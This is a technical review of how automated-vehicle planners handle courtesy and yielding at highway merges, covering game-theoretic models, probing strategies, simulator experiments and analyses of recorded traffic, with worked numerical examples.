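But keeping one's distance isn't always courteous. In a test on recorded US-101 traffic, two neighboring cars were close to the lane marking, and the vehicle drove along the dashed line between them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the best way to be courteous to both, but drivers behind a car straddling two lanes would probably find it discourteous.

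### Making room from the main lane

At a highway interchange, the most familiar courtesy is for a main-lane driver to slow down or change lanes so that someone else can join. Menéndez-Romero, Sezer and colleagues designed a planner for this in *Courtesy Behavior for Highly Automated Vehicles on Highway Interchanges* (2018). It has two options, to cooperate or not, and considers two responses from the joining driver, who either yields or merges in front. A classifier estimates how likely each response is, and the planner chooses the option with the higher expected utility for both cars together:

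$$E[U(a)] = \sum_{r} P(r \mid a)\,U(a,r)$$

where $a$ is the vehicle's action and $r$ is the joining driver's response.

Here is an example with invented utilities, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Automated vehicle | Joining driver merges in front | Joining driver yields | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes room | −2, probability 0.9 | −3, probability 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Keeps its speed | −10, probability 0.2 | −1, probability 0.8 | −2.8 |

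A planner that considered only the most likely response would keep its speed, expecting a utility of −1 instead of −2. Menéndez-Romero and colleagues' rule makes room because there is a 20% chance that the other driver will merge anyway and endanger both cars. The rule hedges as iPCB does, but it also counts the joining driver's comfort, and its predicted response depends on what the vehicle does.

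They added this rule to two existing planners and tested it in simulation and with a real car. The rule improved the combined comfort of the traffic and reduced the number of critical situations. The real-world tests make the evidence stronger than it is for most courtesy planners. But the vehicle in the example makes room mainly to avoid a conflict, so the benefits may come as much from caution as from concern for others.

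*Cooperative Circulating Behavior at Single-Lane Roundabouts* (2018) describes a simpler planner that also starts from the position of the car with priority. The automated vehicle predicts how traffic will develop if it opens a gap for an entering car and if it just follows the car ahead, then compares the two. Following the car ahead resembles the alternative of carrying on as before, but here the vehicle can gain by improving on it. In simulation, the strategy improved traffic coordination by up to 8%.

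### How people judge the vehicle

Most of these planners haven't been evaluated by the drivers they are supposed to be courteous to. Liu and colleagues, for example, argue that their merging vehicle is more acceptable to human drivers because it behaves as they expect. Their evidence is a simulated merge in which the vehicle ended up in front of the more conservative driver. A driver chosen for seeming likely to yield might not consider that very courteous.

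In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) directly questioned twenty drivers who merged from a ramp or drove in the main lane while wearing virtual-reality headsets. The drivers believed another participant was always driving the other car, but in half the trials it was automated. The automated car used a version of Sadigh and colleagues' game-theoretic planner, which Sun and colleagues had cited as an example of aggressive driving.

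The automated vehicle did reasonably well by the usual measures. Collisions occurred in about 3% of its trials and 1% of trials between humans, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But people spent more time looking at the automated car and felt safe less often after the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colors behaved differently, and one described the automated ones as "aggressive, reckless".

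This supports Sun and colleagues' diagnosis that a planner can be effective and still unpleasant to meet. It doesn't test their remedy, because Scarì and colleagues didn't include a version with a courtesy term. Some complaints were about a different problem. One participant wrote that a car didn't seem to know whether to accelerate or stop, and others mentioned abrupt changes of speed. Penalizing the vehicle for inconveniencing others wouldn't necessarily make its intentions clearer. The headsets also had no rear-view mirrors, which probably made merging harder with either kind of partner.

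Even yielding can be hard to interpret. In one scenario of the response-map experiment, when a vehicle yielded, the drivers facing it accelerated, then braked and waited, then accelerated again. A courteous plan that leads to this may inconvenience the other driver more than going first would.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this problem as one of communication. Their lane-change model penalizes moves that make surrounding cars slow down and rewards moves that reveal the vehicle's intention or what the other driver wants. Its error in predicting mandatory lane changes in NGSIM was up to 20% lower than that of a version without communication. In experiments with human drivers, questionnaire scores were positively correlated with the model's communication variables. This suggests that drivers notice some of what these variables measure, but not that the model's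 signals would make a merge easier for them.

Drivers may also take advantage of a vehicle they know to be courteous. In a driving simulator study by Trende, Unni and colleagues, people merging under time pressure accepted significantly more gaps in front of highly automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. If drivers in a hurry learn that such a vehicle will always brake, its passengers will keep losing time to them, regardless of the λ its designers thought was fair.

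## Yielding as the outcome of mutual influence

Whether a driver yields depends partly on the other car. A driver might merge boldly in front of an automated car because it will probably brake, but let another car go first if it seemed likely to keep going. Intentions, cooperation levels and cost weights are all properties of the driver that the automated vehicle has to detect. Game theory instead treats yielding as the result of both drivers' decisions, so the same driver may yield in one encounter and not in the next. In most systems based on this idea, the automated vehicle is on the ramp.

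### A merge as a two-player game

Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, objected that earlier studies mostly considered how main-lane traffic affects the merging car and ignored the reverse. Kita models the interaction as a non-zero-sum game, in which one driver's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss. Each driver forecasts what the other will do and picks the action that is best for themselves. Giving way in this model means moving to the next lane rather than slowing down.

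Here is an invented game in which each driver either goes or yields. The ramp driver's payoff comes first.

| | Main-lane driver goes | Main-lane driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp driver goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Ramp driver yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The main-lane driver and the ramp driver each do best by going if the other yields and by yielding if the other goes. There are therefore two stable outcomes, and in each of them one driver goes and the other yields. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither driver can gain by changing their action alone. The two drivers have identical preferences, so their preferences can't explain which of them yields.

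There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers act at random. If the other driver goes with probability $q$, going pays $2(1-q) - 10q = 2 - 12q$ on average, and yielding pays $q$. The two are equal when

$$q = \frac{2}{13} \approx 0.15$$

If both drivers go with this probability, they collide in 2.4% of encounters and both hold back in 72%. Each earns 0.15 on average, much less than the 1 they could get by reliably letting the other go first.

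The mixed equilibrium is a poor prediction of what drivers do. Suppose the ramp driver's lane is ending, so that driver's payoff from yielding is −4 if the main-lane driver goes and −5 if both yield. In the new mixed equilibrium, the ramp driver still goes with probability 2/13, but the main-lane driver's probability of going rises to 7/13, because each driver's probability has to leave the other indifferent between going and yielding. It is hard to believe that main-lane drivers go more often because the ramp driver has a greater need to merge.

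The number 2/13 is more useful as a threshold. In the original game, a driver should go only if the probability that the other will go is below 2/13, which means the other will yield with a probability above 11/13, or about 0.85. An automated vehicle can apply this rule to its belief about the other driver, but the other driver is also judging what the vehicle will do. By accelerating early, the vehicle can make the other driver more confident that it will go, and so more likely to yield.

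### Games fitted to recorded merges

A 2007 model by H. X. Liu and three co-authors gives the drivers more specific aims. The ramp driver wants to spend as little time as possible in the acceleration lane, and the main-lane driver wants to avoid changing speed. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, describe both this model and Kita's, and criticize Kita's for assuming that speeds are constant and drivers have perfect information.

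In Kang and Rakha's own game, the ramp driver can change lanes, wait for the main-lane car to pass, or overtake it and use the gap ahead. The main-lane driver can yield or block. The payoffs depend on how close the cars are in time, and the ramp driver has an extra incentive to merge once the remaining lane is shorter than a safe distance. If the safe distance is 100 m, this incentive is 0.25 with 50 m left and 0.81 with 10 m left.

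The drivers play the game again every half second, and the model adds up their payoffs over time so that a slight change in speed doesn't reverse a decision. In the best version, each new payoff counts 1.4 times as much as the one before, so a payoff from a second ago counts about half as much as the current one.

Kang and Rakha fitted the game to 685 observations from US-101 and correctly predicted the drivers' actions in about 86% of another 819. Some actions are far more common than others in the data, so always guessing the most common one might also score well. A version in which the drivers play only once was about as accurate as the repeated game, so the data don't show that earlier rounds matter.

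The number of rounds matters much more when the game controls the cars. *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) simulated heavy traffic on a highway with a 40 m acceleration lane and compared the games with an older rule under which main-lane drivers never cooperate.

| Model | Vehicles per hour | Merges per hour | Merging crashes per hour |
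|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule without cooperation | 7,276 | 1,737 | 0 |
| 2007 game, played once | 10,029 | 2,509 | 736 |
| Kang and Rakha's repeated game | 8,657 | 2,179 | 226 |

On a road modeled on Interstate 80, the repeated game produced almost no crashes, but the 2007 game still produced one for every three or four merges. Solernou and colleagues explain that drivers who play only once can't correct a wrong outcome. Some of the crashes were due to the test itself, because a ramp car that had decided to merge did so at the end of its lane even if this was dangerous. Still, a crash rate this high is strong evidence against deciding once who will yield and then acting on it.

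### Planning against the driver's best response

A game with two actions can't represent how hard someone brakes. In a dynamic game, each driver chooses a whole path, and the payoffs depend on both paths. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) explains that such games are hard to solve because the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the cars. Two cars, each with a two-dimensional position, a heading and a speed, need eight quantities. Dividing each into only 20 values gives 25.6 billion combinations. The paper suggests using a simplified model of the cars' motion for the strategic part, since human drivers probably don't work through the detailed physics either.

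An automated vehicle's best plan depends on the human driver's plan, which in turn depends on the vehicle's. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids this circularity by modeling the interaction as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The vehicle chooses first, and the driver observes its choice and responds.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, plan in this way. (Scarì and colleagues tested a version of this planner with human drivers.) For each plan $u_R$ that the vehicle could follow, the planner calculates the response that would be best for the human driver:

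$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H)$$

It then chooses the plan that gives the vehicle the highest reward once the driver has responded:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

$R_R$ is the vehicle's reward, and $R_H$ is the driver's reward, which the researchers learn from examples of human driving.

The main argument for this method is that it prevents freezing, because the planner can predict that a gap will open if the vehicle starts to move over. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) also makes this argument.

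A planner that accounts for its influence on other drivers can also find tactics nobody programmed. Sadigh and colleagues' vehicle merged in front of a driver to slow them down and blocked two lanes to make a driver use a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first, which shows that a vehicle can also influence drivers in order to be courteous. Their user study suggests these moves affect people as intended.

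In the invented game, the vehicle gets its preferred outcome by moving first. If it commits to going, the driver's best response is to yield, and the vehicle earns 2. If it commits to yielding, it earns 1. A planner that assumes the vehicle moves first will therefore always choose to go, even though the driver's preferences have not changed. If the driver also expects to move first, both go and collide.

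Sun and colleagues make the same simplification, assuming that the human only responds to the vehicle and doesn't try to influence it. Their courtesy term limits how far the planner exploits this assumption, but it doesn't correct the prediction if the driver doesn't behave as assumed.

### When either driver may lead

Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023) note in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* that most leader-follower planners make the automated vehicle the leader, often without a clear reason, although roles on the road can change. A planner can instead treat the driver's role, leader or follower, as a hidden variable and keep a probability for each value. The role is discrete, but the driver's movement is still continuous, because a follower may brake gently or hard depending on what the vehicle does. In the invented game, the vehicle should go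 only if the probability that the driver is a follower is above 11/13.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the vehicle chooses a gap and decides whether to stay in its lane, change lanes or move partway across. The driver behind the gap either asserts their position or yields. The planner simulates the combinations of these actions, calculates how bad each would be for both sides, and finds the Nash and leader-follower equilibria. The driver may be acting on a different equilibrium from the one that is best for the vehicle, so the planner prepares for more than one.

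It does this with branching predictive control, which keeps a separate plan for each hypothesis about the driver. All the plans have to start with the same action, because the vehicle can't yet tell which hypothesis is true.

Suppose the best acceleration is 1 m/s² if the driver yields and −2 m/s² if the driver doesn't, and the probability of yielding is 0.7. If the penalty grows with the square of the difference from the best value, the best shared acceleration is

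$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-2) = 0.1 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The merging vehicle keeps nearly the same speed for now, with one plan for merging and another for retreating. Only the opening part that the two plans share has to be safe whether or not the other driver yields. A single plan would have to be safe in both cases for its full length, which could rule out merging altogether.

To save time, Zhang and colleagues let the plan split only once, after the first step of 0.1 s, and treat the driver's behavior as known from then on, although 0.1 s is rarely long enough to find out what the driver will do. The vehicle replans ten times a second, so it can correct its course, but each plan is still based on the uncertainty ending sooner than it usually does.

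The researchers tested six planners on 100 merges from the INTERACTION recording, each lasting 4 s. In replayed traffic, neither the branching planner nor a similar one without branches had any collisions. A planner that always expected drivers to yield and a leader-follower planner had one collision each, and two other game-based planners had six and five. When the other cars could react, only those last two planners had collisions, with two and one respectively.

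A difference of one collision in 100 merges isn't reliable. Zhang and colleagues explain that the planners that assumed cooperation did well among reacting cars because those cars did cooperate. A simulation full of accommodating drivers can therefore make an aggressive vehicle look safe. In one replayed merge, a main-lane driver slowed for a second and then sped up. The vehicle whose planner always assumed yielding didn't abandon its merge in time and crashed, while the one with the branching planner returned to its lane.

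### Probing

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes how drivers who want to change lanes often start edging over and the cars in the next lane slow down. An automated vehicle can make a similar small move partly to learn how the other driver will respond, which is called probing.

Sadigh and colleagues give the vehicle an explicit reward for what it learns:

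$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the vehicle's belief, a measure of uncertainty. For two possible intentions, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. $\lambda$ sets the weight on reaching the vehicle's goal relative to learning.

Suppose the vehicle believes there is a 0.5 probability that the other driver will yield. A nudge would move this probability to 0.9 or 0.1, reducing the entropy by 0.53 bits, while watching would move it to 0.6 or 0.4, reducing the entropy by only 0.03 bits. If the nudge lowers the goal reward by 0.2, the vehicle should nudge when $\lambda$ is below about 2.5.

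A nudge changes the driver's situation as well as testing the driver. Zhang and colleagues' simulated drivers follow the IDM, but they treat a merging car as farther away while it is still to one side:

$$\text{perceived gap} = \text{actual gap} \times \beta^{\,2y/w}$$

where $y$ is the sideways distance between the cars, $w$ is the lane width, and $\beta$ is higher for drivers who are less willing to yield. The table gives the perceived gap when the actual gap is 20 m.

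| Driver | Merging car a full lane away | Half a lane away | In the driver's lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, β = 1.1 | 24 m | 22 m | 20 m |
| Reluctant, β = 2 | 80 m | 40 m | 20 m |

The willing driver reacts almost as strongly before the nudge as after it. The reluctant driver may not brake until the merging vehicle moves halfway over, even though $\beta$ hasn't changed. Braking after a nudge is weak evidence that a driver is cooperative, because the nudge may have caused it.

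### Testing drivers by accelerating

The 2025 planner by Liu and colleagues narrows down each driver's style on a scale from 0 to 1 and probes drivers by accelerating. The vehicle can merge or yield, and the main-lane driver can yield or accelerate. The planner calculates how much time and acceleration each option would take if one car must reach the merge point a set time before the other. A driver's style determines how they weigh saving time against avoiding strong acceleration.

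In the merge described at the start, suppose this set time is 1 s. The main-lane driver can yield by braking at an average of 1.5 m/s². Arriving a second before the ramp car would require accelerating at 18 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. By the planner's formula, any driver with a style below about 0.99 should yield. Watching the driver yield would therefore reveal almost nothing about their style, because drivers with very different styles would respond the same way.

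To predict the response, the planner uses evolutionary game theory, which doesn't require drivers to find the best answer at once. It imagines that each driver's probability of yielding shifts gradually towards whichever action pays more. In the invented game, a driver's probability of yielding $p$ would change at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(11 - 13q)$$

where $q$ is now the probability that the other driver yields. Above 11/13, the driver shifts towards going, and below it towards yielding. Unless the two drivers start out exactly alike, they end up with one going and the other yielding. This is a more believable account of how drivers avoid the mixed equilibrium, but gradual adjustment takes many rounds and a merge lasts only a few seconds.

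Liu and colleagues ran the vehicle with five simulated main-lane cars, all starting at 10 m/s. In the example described earlier, one driver sped up after the test, and the vehicle merged in front of the next driver instead. When they gave the driver who had sped up a longer time headway, the vehicle merged ahead of that car. When all five drivers had short headways, the vehicle kept slowing down until it could merge.

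It's unclear whether the driver who sped up was refusing to yield. The simulated drivers follow the IDM, which makes a car close the gap to the car ahead when that gap is larger than the driver prefers. This driver was about 36 m behind the next car and preferred a headway of around 1 s, or 10 m at that speed, so the driver may have sped up regardless of what the automated vehicle did.

In the 100 test runs, the new planner disturbed the main lane least. Main-lane cars had an average jerk of 0.25 m/s³, compared with 0.31 to 0.42 m/s³ under three other planners. Those three had collision rates of 0%, 1% and 6%, exactly the rates Zhang and colleagues had reported for the same types of planner in replayed traffic. With so few collisions, the match may be a coincidence, but one would expect fewer collisions in the test runs because the cars there could react, unlike replayed ones.

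The planner also assumes that a driver's style never changes with circumstances. Some drivers might make room for a vehicle that waits but close the gap when it accelerates at them. The planner would classify them as aggressive, even though its own test provoked the response.

### Predictions that depend on the vehicle's plan

In August 2026, *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* combined probing with a learned model of traffic. The model predicts, one step at a time, how the surrounding cars will move, similar to how a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions depend partly on what the automated vehicle plans to do.

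This is circular, because the vehicle needs a prediction to choose a plan and a plan to make the prediction. The planner gets around this by trial:

1. It makes many random variations of its current plan and groups similar ones together.
2. For each group, it generates several possible responses from the other cars.
3. It scores each plan for progress and collision risk, averaged over these responses.
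4. It blends the plans, giving much more weight to those with low costs, then carries out the first step and starts again.

If a plan leaves it unclear whether the other driver will yield, that driver's predicted positions spread over a larger area, which tends to raise the collision risk. A plan that makes the response clear early therefore tends to score better, even though the planner has no separate reward for learning how the driver will respond.

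The researchers compared the planner with four simpler versions that used the same prediction model. They report 20 runs for each type of merge.

| Version | Collisions, ramp merge | Time, ramp merge | Completed merges, adjacent lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0% | 8.3 s | 75% |
| Predictions ignore the vehicle's plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 37.5% |
| Predictions use only the previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s | 56.25% |
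| One predicted response per plan | 20% | 7.5 s | 62.5% |
| Probabilities of responses stay fixed | 15% | 9.1 s | 56.25% |

The ramp results are promising, but with so few runs, even a difference of five collisions would occur by chance in about one in 20 comparisons between equally safe planners. The adjacent-lane percentages don't fit 20 runs, because 37.5% of 20 is 7.5 merges, but they would fit 16 runs.

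The simulated drivers followed the MR-IDM, a model that Holley and colleagues had based on real ramp merges, and the drivers' cooperativeness varied between runs. The planner predicted their behavior with a separate learned model, not the rule that controlled them, which made the test harder than many earlier ones. But the automated vehicle averaged only about 2.5 m/s in the ramp merges and 3.4 m/s in the adjacent-lane merges. At these speeds, typical of a traffic jam, it had more time to test whether a driver would yield, and to back off, than it would on an open highway.

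All three simpler versions that considered the vehicle's influence on others collided more often than the one that ignored it. The paper attributes this to overestimating cooperation. Making predictions depend on the vehicle's plan treats the vehicle as the leader, so the planner may assume that everyone else will adapt.

The training data could make this worse. People usually merge when someone has made room, so recordings contain many merging cars with a yielding driver behind them. A model could learn from this that merging makes drivers yield, when often the driver had yielded first. It would then predict that drivers will make room even for a vehicle that merges without waiting for a gap.

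### Influence or pressure

An automated vehicle can't avoid influencing other drivers. If it waits at the end of the ramp, it affects the drivers behind it, and if it hesitates beside a gap, the main-lane driver has to guess what it will do. In dense traffic, human drivers have to move before the gap is large enough, and an automated vehicle that isn't allowed to do this will freeze. A clear early move may also be easier for others to deal with than a series of cautious ones.

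An automated vehicle's planner that predicts drivers will brake to avoid a crash can force them to brake by merging in front of them. In the data, a driver who yielded because the vehicle left no alternative will look the same as one who yielded willingly. If engineers then use these encounters to update the model, it will predict even more yielding, and the vehicle will merge more aggressively.

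A wrong prediction is the greater danger. In the invented game, a vehicle that estimates a 0.95 probability that the other driver will yield expects a payoff of 1.4 from going. If the true probability is 0.7, the average payoff from going is −1.6, compared with 0.3 from yielding. Hu and colleagues criticize best-response planning on these grounds. They say it assumes full control over other vehicles and may become aggressive because it is overconfident in its driver model. Experiments with human drivers also indicate that the assumption that people continuously choose their best response is doubtful.

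Hu and colleagues instead have the vehicle learn how others respond. It trains for 20,000 episodes among cars that strictly follow the right of way, then for 50,000 more among copies of itself with different driver types. This approach needs no formula for the other driver, but the vehicle learns how its copies respond, and people may respond differently.

A reasonable compromise is to let the vehicle make a move that invites a driver to yield, provided it can still safely back out if the driver refuses. Isele's planner already requires such a way out. Zhang and colleagues' branches serve a similar purpose, and the vehicle needs them most when it assigns a high probability to the driver yielding, because it is then most likely to commit. Being able to back out does more to prevent collisions than discourtesy, since a driver may find even a harmless nudge unpleasant.

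### When each driver misreads the other

A driver can only respond to what they think the automated vehicle will do. Suppose a careful driver in the invented game wrongly believes that the vehicle will yield with a probability of 0.9. The driver's expected payoff is then 0.8 for going and 0.1 for yielding, so the driver goes. If the vehicle's software assumes that the driver knows the vehicle is about to go, it can explain this choice only by inferring that the driver doesn't mind a crash, when the driver has actually misjudged what the vehicle will do.

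Wang, Ren and colleagues, in *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, call this problem "double-blindness". Their vehicle simultaneously estimates how aggressive the other driver is and how aggressive that driver thinks the vehicle is. With two levels of aggressiveness, there are four combinations. The vehicle calculates what the driver should have done under each combination, then keeps the combinations that best match what it observed.

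The researchers simulated an intersection, not a merge, with 50 encounters for each pairing of drivers. When both drivers were non-aggressive, the vehicle assigned an average probability of 73% to the correct answer, compared with 53% for a version that assumed the driver already knew the vehicle's intent. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the other three pairings. The researchers suggest that aggressive drivers' behavior reveals that they are aggressive, whatever they believe about the vehicle.

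Even a cautious vehicle can be discourteous if it misjudges the other driver. In one run, the vehicle met an aggressive driver and assumed that the driver knew it was cautious. It therefore wrongly concluded that the driver was cautious too, and kept moving forward until it had to brake abruptly. The version that allowed for the driver misunderstanding it recognized the aggression earlier and stopped before the intersection. Both versions gave safety the same weight, so increasing that weight would not have addressed the cause.

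Courtesy can also be confusing if the other driver doesn't expect it. Wang and colleagues tested Sun and colleagues' courtesy term, using full help to the other driver as the baseline, and found that a vehicle braked to a stop to let the other driver through even when it was much closer to the intersection. They argue that the other driver would expect the closer vehicle to go, and they limit their own vehicle to courteous actions that belong to an equilibrium. Their vehicle acted as if it were aggressive to make the other driver yield when courtesy had no weight, and did what it inferred the driver would prefer when the weight was high.

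The vehicle also needs an accurate estimate of how hard the other car can accelerate and brake. In another simulation, it overestimated both by a factor of ten, interpreted the car's slow acceleration as a sign that the driver would stop, went ahead and collided. A loaded truck on a ramp could cause the same mistake, because its driver may appear to be yielding while accelerating as hard as possible.

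## How human drivers settle a merge

A driver may let another car go first because of where the two cars are, not because of the driver's intentions. These causes are hard to separate in recordings of traffic because researchers can't control the cars' starting positions or speeds, as they can in a simulator. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had pairs of people merge and varied both cars' starting positions and speeds. Earlier simulator studies of merging had fixed one driver's behavior in advance, so two people couldn't negotiate the merge.

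### The Delft experiment

Eighteen people took part at Delft University of Technology, in nine fixed pairs. Each participant saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled one with gas and brake pedals, but couldn't steer. The two participants couldn't see each other and wore headphones, so they could communicate only through their cars' movements.

Each car went through a 50 m tunnel, then a 50 m approach to the merge point. Drivers could watch both cars in the tunnel but gained control only once both had come out. Either both cars started at 10 m/s, or one started at 10.4 m/s and the other at 9.6 m/s. Neither driver had the right of way. Drivers were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and the steering wheel vibrated when they strayed from that speed. After a collision, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

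Siebinga and colleagues defined each starting condition by the cars' difference in speed and their projected headway, which is the distance between the front bumpers at the merge point if both cars keep their initial speed. The projected headway was never more than 4 m and the cars were 4.5 m long, so they would always collide if neither driver reacted. Each pair of drivers drove each of the 11 conditions ten times. Of the 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision.

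### Starting positions mostly decide the order

In five of the ten conditions where the cars differed, the same car went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. Another condition had a single exception, and in the other four, one car went first in a large majority of trials. Only the condition with no difference between the cars was close to an even split.

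The table combines mirror-image conditions and describes each from the perspective of the driver who usually went first. The lead at the start follows from the speeds and the length of the track. The last column comes from Siebinga and colleagues' regression on the outcomes and omits a small difference between left and right drivers.

| Projected headway | Speed compared with the other car | Lead when the drivers gain control | How often this driver went first | Estimate from the regression |
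|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.8 m/s slower | 7.5 m | Always | 99.9% |
| 2 m | 0.8 m/s slower | 5.7 m | All but one trial | 99% |
| 4 m | Same | 4.0 m | Always | 99% |
| 0 m | 0.8 m/s slower | 3.8 m | Large majority | 94% |
| 4 m | 0.8 m/s faster | 0.2 m | Large majority | 87% |
| 0 m | Same | 0 m | About half | 50% |

The full regression is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 1.15\,h - 3.41\,\Delta v - 0.32$$

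where $P$ is the probability that the left driver goes first, $h$ is that driver's projected headway in meters, and $\Delta v$ is how much faster that driver's car is in m/s. An extra 1 m/s therefore cancels about 3 m of projected headway.

When two cars are due at the merge point at the same time, the faster driver is less likely to go first. This is because the faster car has to be farther back, and drivers who start ahead tend to stay ahead.

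This is a problem for models that use only arrival times. In all three rows with a projected headway of 4 m, one car is due about 0.4 s before the other, yet the chance that it goes first ranges from 87% to 99.9%. The rule behind the cooperation level $c$ is also based on comparing arrival times, so it can't reproduce the fourth row, where both drivers were due at the same moment and the faster one usually let the slower one go first. Siebinga and colleagues recommend using both projected headway and relative speed instead of reducing them to a single arrival time.

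The two-valued models that learn intentions from who arrived first may also benefit from the effect of starting positions. If those positions largely determine who goes first, a model can predict the order well without detecting anything about the driver's intention.

### What is left for disposition

The regression also gives a separate estimate for each pair of drivers. In the equal condition, the left driver's chance of going first ranges from 24% in one pair to 54% in another. When the left driver has a projected headway of 4 m and the speeds are equal, those chances rise to 97% and 99%. Differences between pairs therefore matter mainly when neither car has a clear advantage.

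These estimates alone would be weak evidence, because this kind of regression always compresses differences near 0% and 100%. But the raw outcomes support them, as none of the nine pairs produced an exception in the five one-sided conditions.

Siebinga and colleagues used a pilot experiment to find roughly where the advantage passes from one driver to the other, and they deliberately kept most of their conditions away from that boundary. The figure of five out of ten reflects this choice, so it doesn't show how often real merges are one-sided. The participants also had little to gain from going first, because their task was to keep their speed. A driver who is late for work might contest a merge that these participants gave up.

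Disposition may have more influence on how much each driver does to avoid a collision. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* describes a pair in which the right driver barely changed speed, so the left driver had to do most of the adjusting. In other pairs, both drivers contributed. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, 2026) reanalyzed the experiment and found that both drivers changed speed substantially in 53% of trials.

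The order in which drivers merge doesn't show whether they were courteous. A driver who goes first may have sped up to clear the way, and one who goes second may have done nothing to help.

### Constant acceleration between decisions

When Siebinga and colleagues plotted the cars' speeds over time, many of the lines formed triangles because the drivers held the pedal at one level and then abruptly changed it. The researchers call this intermittent piecewise-constant control. For example, a driver who brakes at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds and then accelerates at the same rate for two seconds slows from 10 m/s to 9 m/s, returns to 10 m/s, and ends up 2 m behind where they would have been at a steady 10 m/s.

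Many drivers acted as soon as they gained control. In most trials without a collision, the driver who would go first began by accelerating and the other began by braking. They had apparently formed matching expectations in the tunnel, just from watching the cars.

The researchers measured each pair's conflict resolution time, which runs from when the drivers gain control to the first moment when the cars would no longer collide if both kept their current speed. According to a second regression, this time averages about 1.6 s when the cars start even. It averages about 0.6 s when the speeds are equal and the driver who goes first has a projected headway of 4 m. The merge point is still more than four seconds away at that stage, so an automated vehicle that waits several seconds to be sure of a driver's intention may miss most of the negotiation.

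The triangles are evidence against models in which drivers continuously optimize, such as the game-theoretic planners of Sadigh and colleagues and Schwarting and colleagues. Many such models penalize the squared difference between a driver's actual and desired speed. A driver who kept minimizing that penalty would adjust the acceleration gradually, so the line would curve. Siebinga and colleagues argue that people instead keep a plan until it is no longer good enough, then look for a new one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing.

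The researchers acknowledge that drivers may still optimize when they choose a new plan. A driver who also dislikes moving the pedal might rationally hold it still. So the experiment is much clearer evidence against smooth, continuous adjustment than against optimization.

The difference could affect estimates of how much drivers care about others. Suppose a main-lane driver notices a ramp car but sticks to the current plan for another second before braking. A model that assumes continuous optimization would make the driver look selfish during that second and considerate afterwards, even though the driver's concern for others never changed.

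Drivers can make decisions at discrete moments without being simply willing or unwilling to yield. Between those moments, some drivers accelerated or braked much harder than others. Even for one pair of drivers in one starting condition, the gap at the merge point ranged from 0 to 9 m. Recording only whether a driver yielded leaves out this variation.

Some features of the experiment probably made the drivers' behavior more regular than it would be on a highway. The view from above made speeds easier to judge, and the task was simpler because drivers did not have to steer. Each participant also met the same opponent 110 times and could learn that person's habits, which may partly explain why their first actions were compatible. The most serious limitation is probably that neither driver had right of way, because on a real ramp right of way could matter more than a small lead. The cars also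 travelled at only about 36 km/h, and their initial speeds differed by at most 0.8 m/s.

### "Courteous" and "rude" drivers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, inferred courtesy from the outcome of merges at the Chinese highway entrance in the INTERACTION recording. They timed each merge from when the ramp car's left front wheel crossed the lane marking to when the car's center was on the marking. They labeled a merge "rude" if a main-lane car that began behind the ramp car finished ahead of it, and "courteous" otherwise. By this rule, 288 merges were rude and 789 were courteous.

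The ramp cars travelled 27.5 m during the rude merges and 18.4 m during the courteous ones. In the rude merges, the ramp car slowed and often ran alongside the main-lane car until that car had passed. Wang and colleagues suggest that courtesy may make traffic more efficient.

Siebinga and colleagues object that the starting positions may explain much of the difference between rude and courteous merges. Suppose two main-lane drivers both keep a constant speed, doing nothing to help or hinder the ramp driver. One starts 2 m behind the ramp car and is 3 m/s faster, passes it, and counts as rude. The other starts 15 m behind at the ramp car's speed, stays behind, and counts as courteous.

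The longer merging distance has the same problem. A ramp driver with a car alongside has to wait for it to pass, whether the other driver is inconsiderate or too far forward to drop back comfortably.

Wang and colleagues' measurements are partly consistent with this objection. In the rude merges, the passing car changed its speed only slightly, while the next car behind slowed to let the ramp car in. A "rude" merge could therefore include one driver who carried on and another who made room. The rule also misses refusals that happened before the ramp car's wheel touched the marking. If a main-lane driver closed the gap and got ahead just before that moment, the merge could still count as courteous.

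Despite this objection, drivers may differ in how courteous they are. In the courteous merges, the car behind tended to slow and leave more room. To separate courtesy from position, researchers would have to compare drivers who started at nearly the same positions and speeds.

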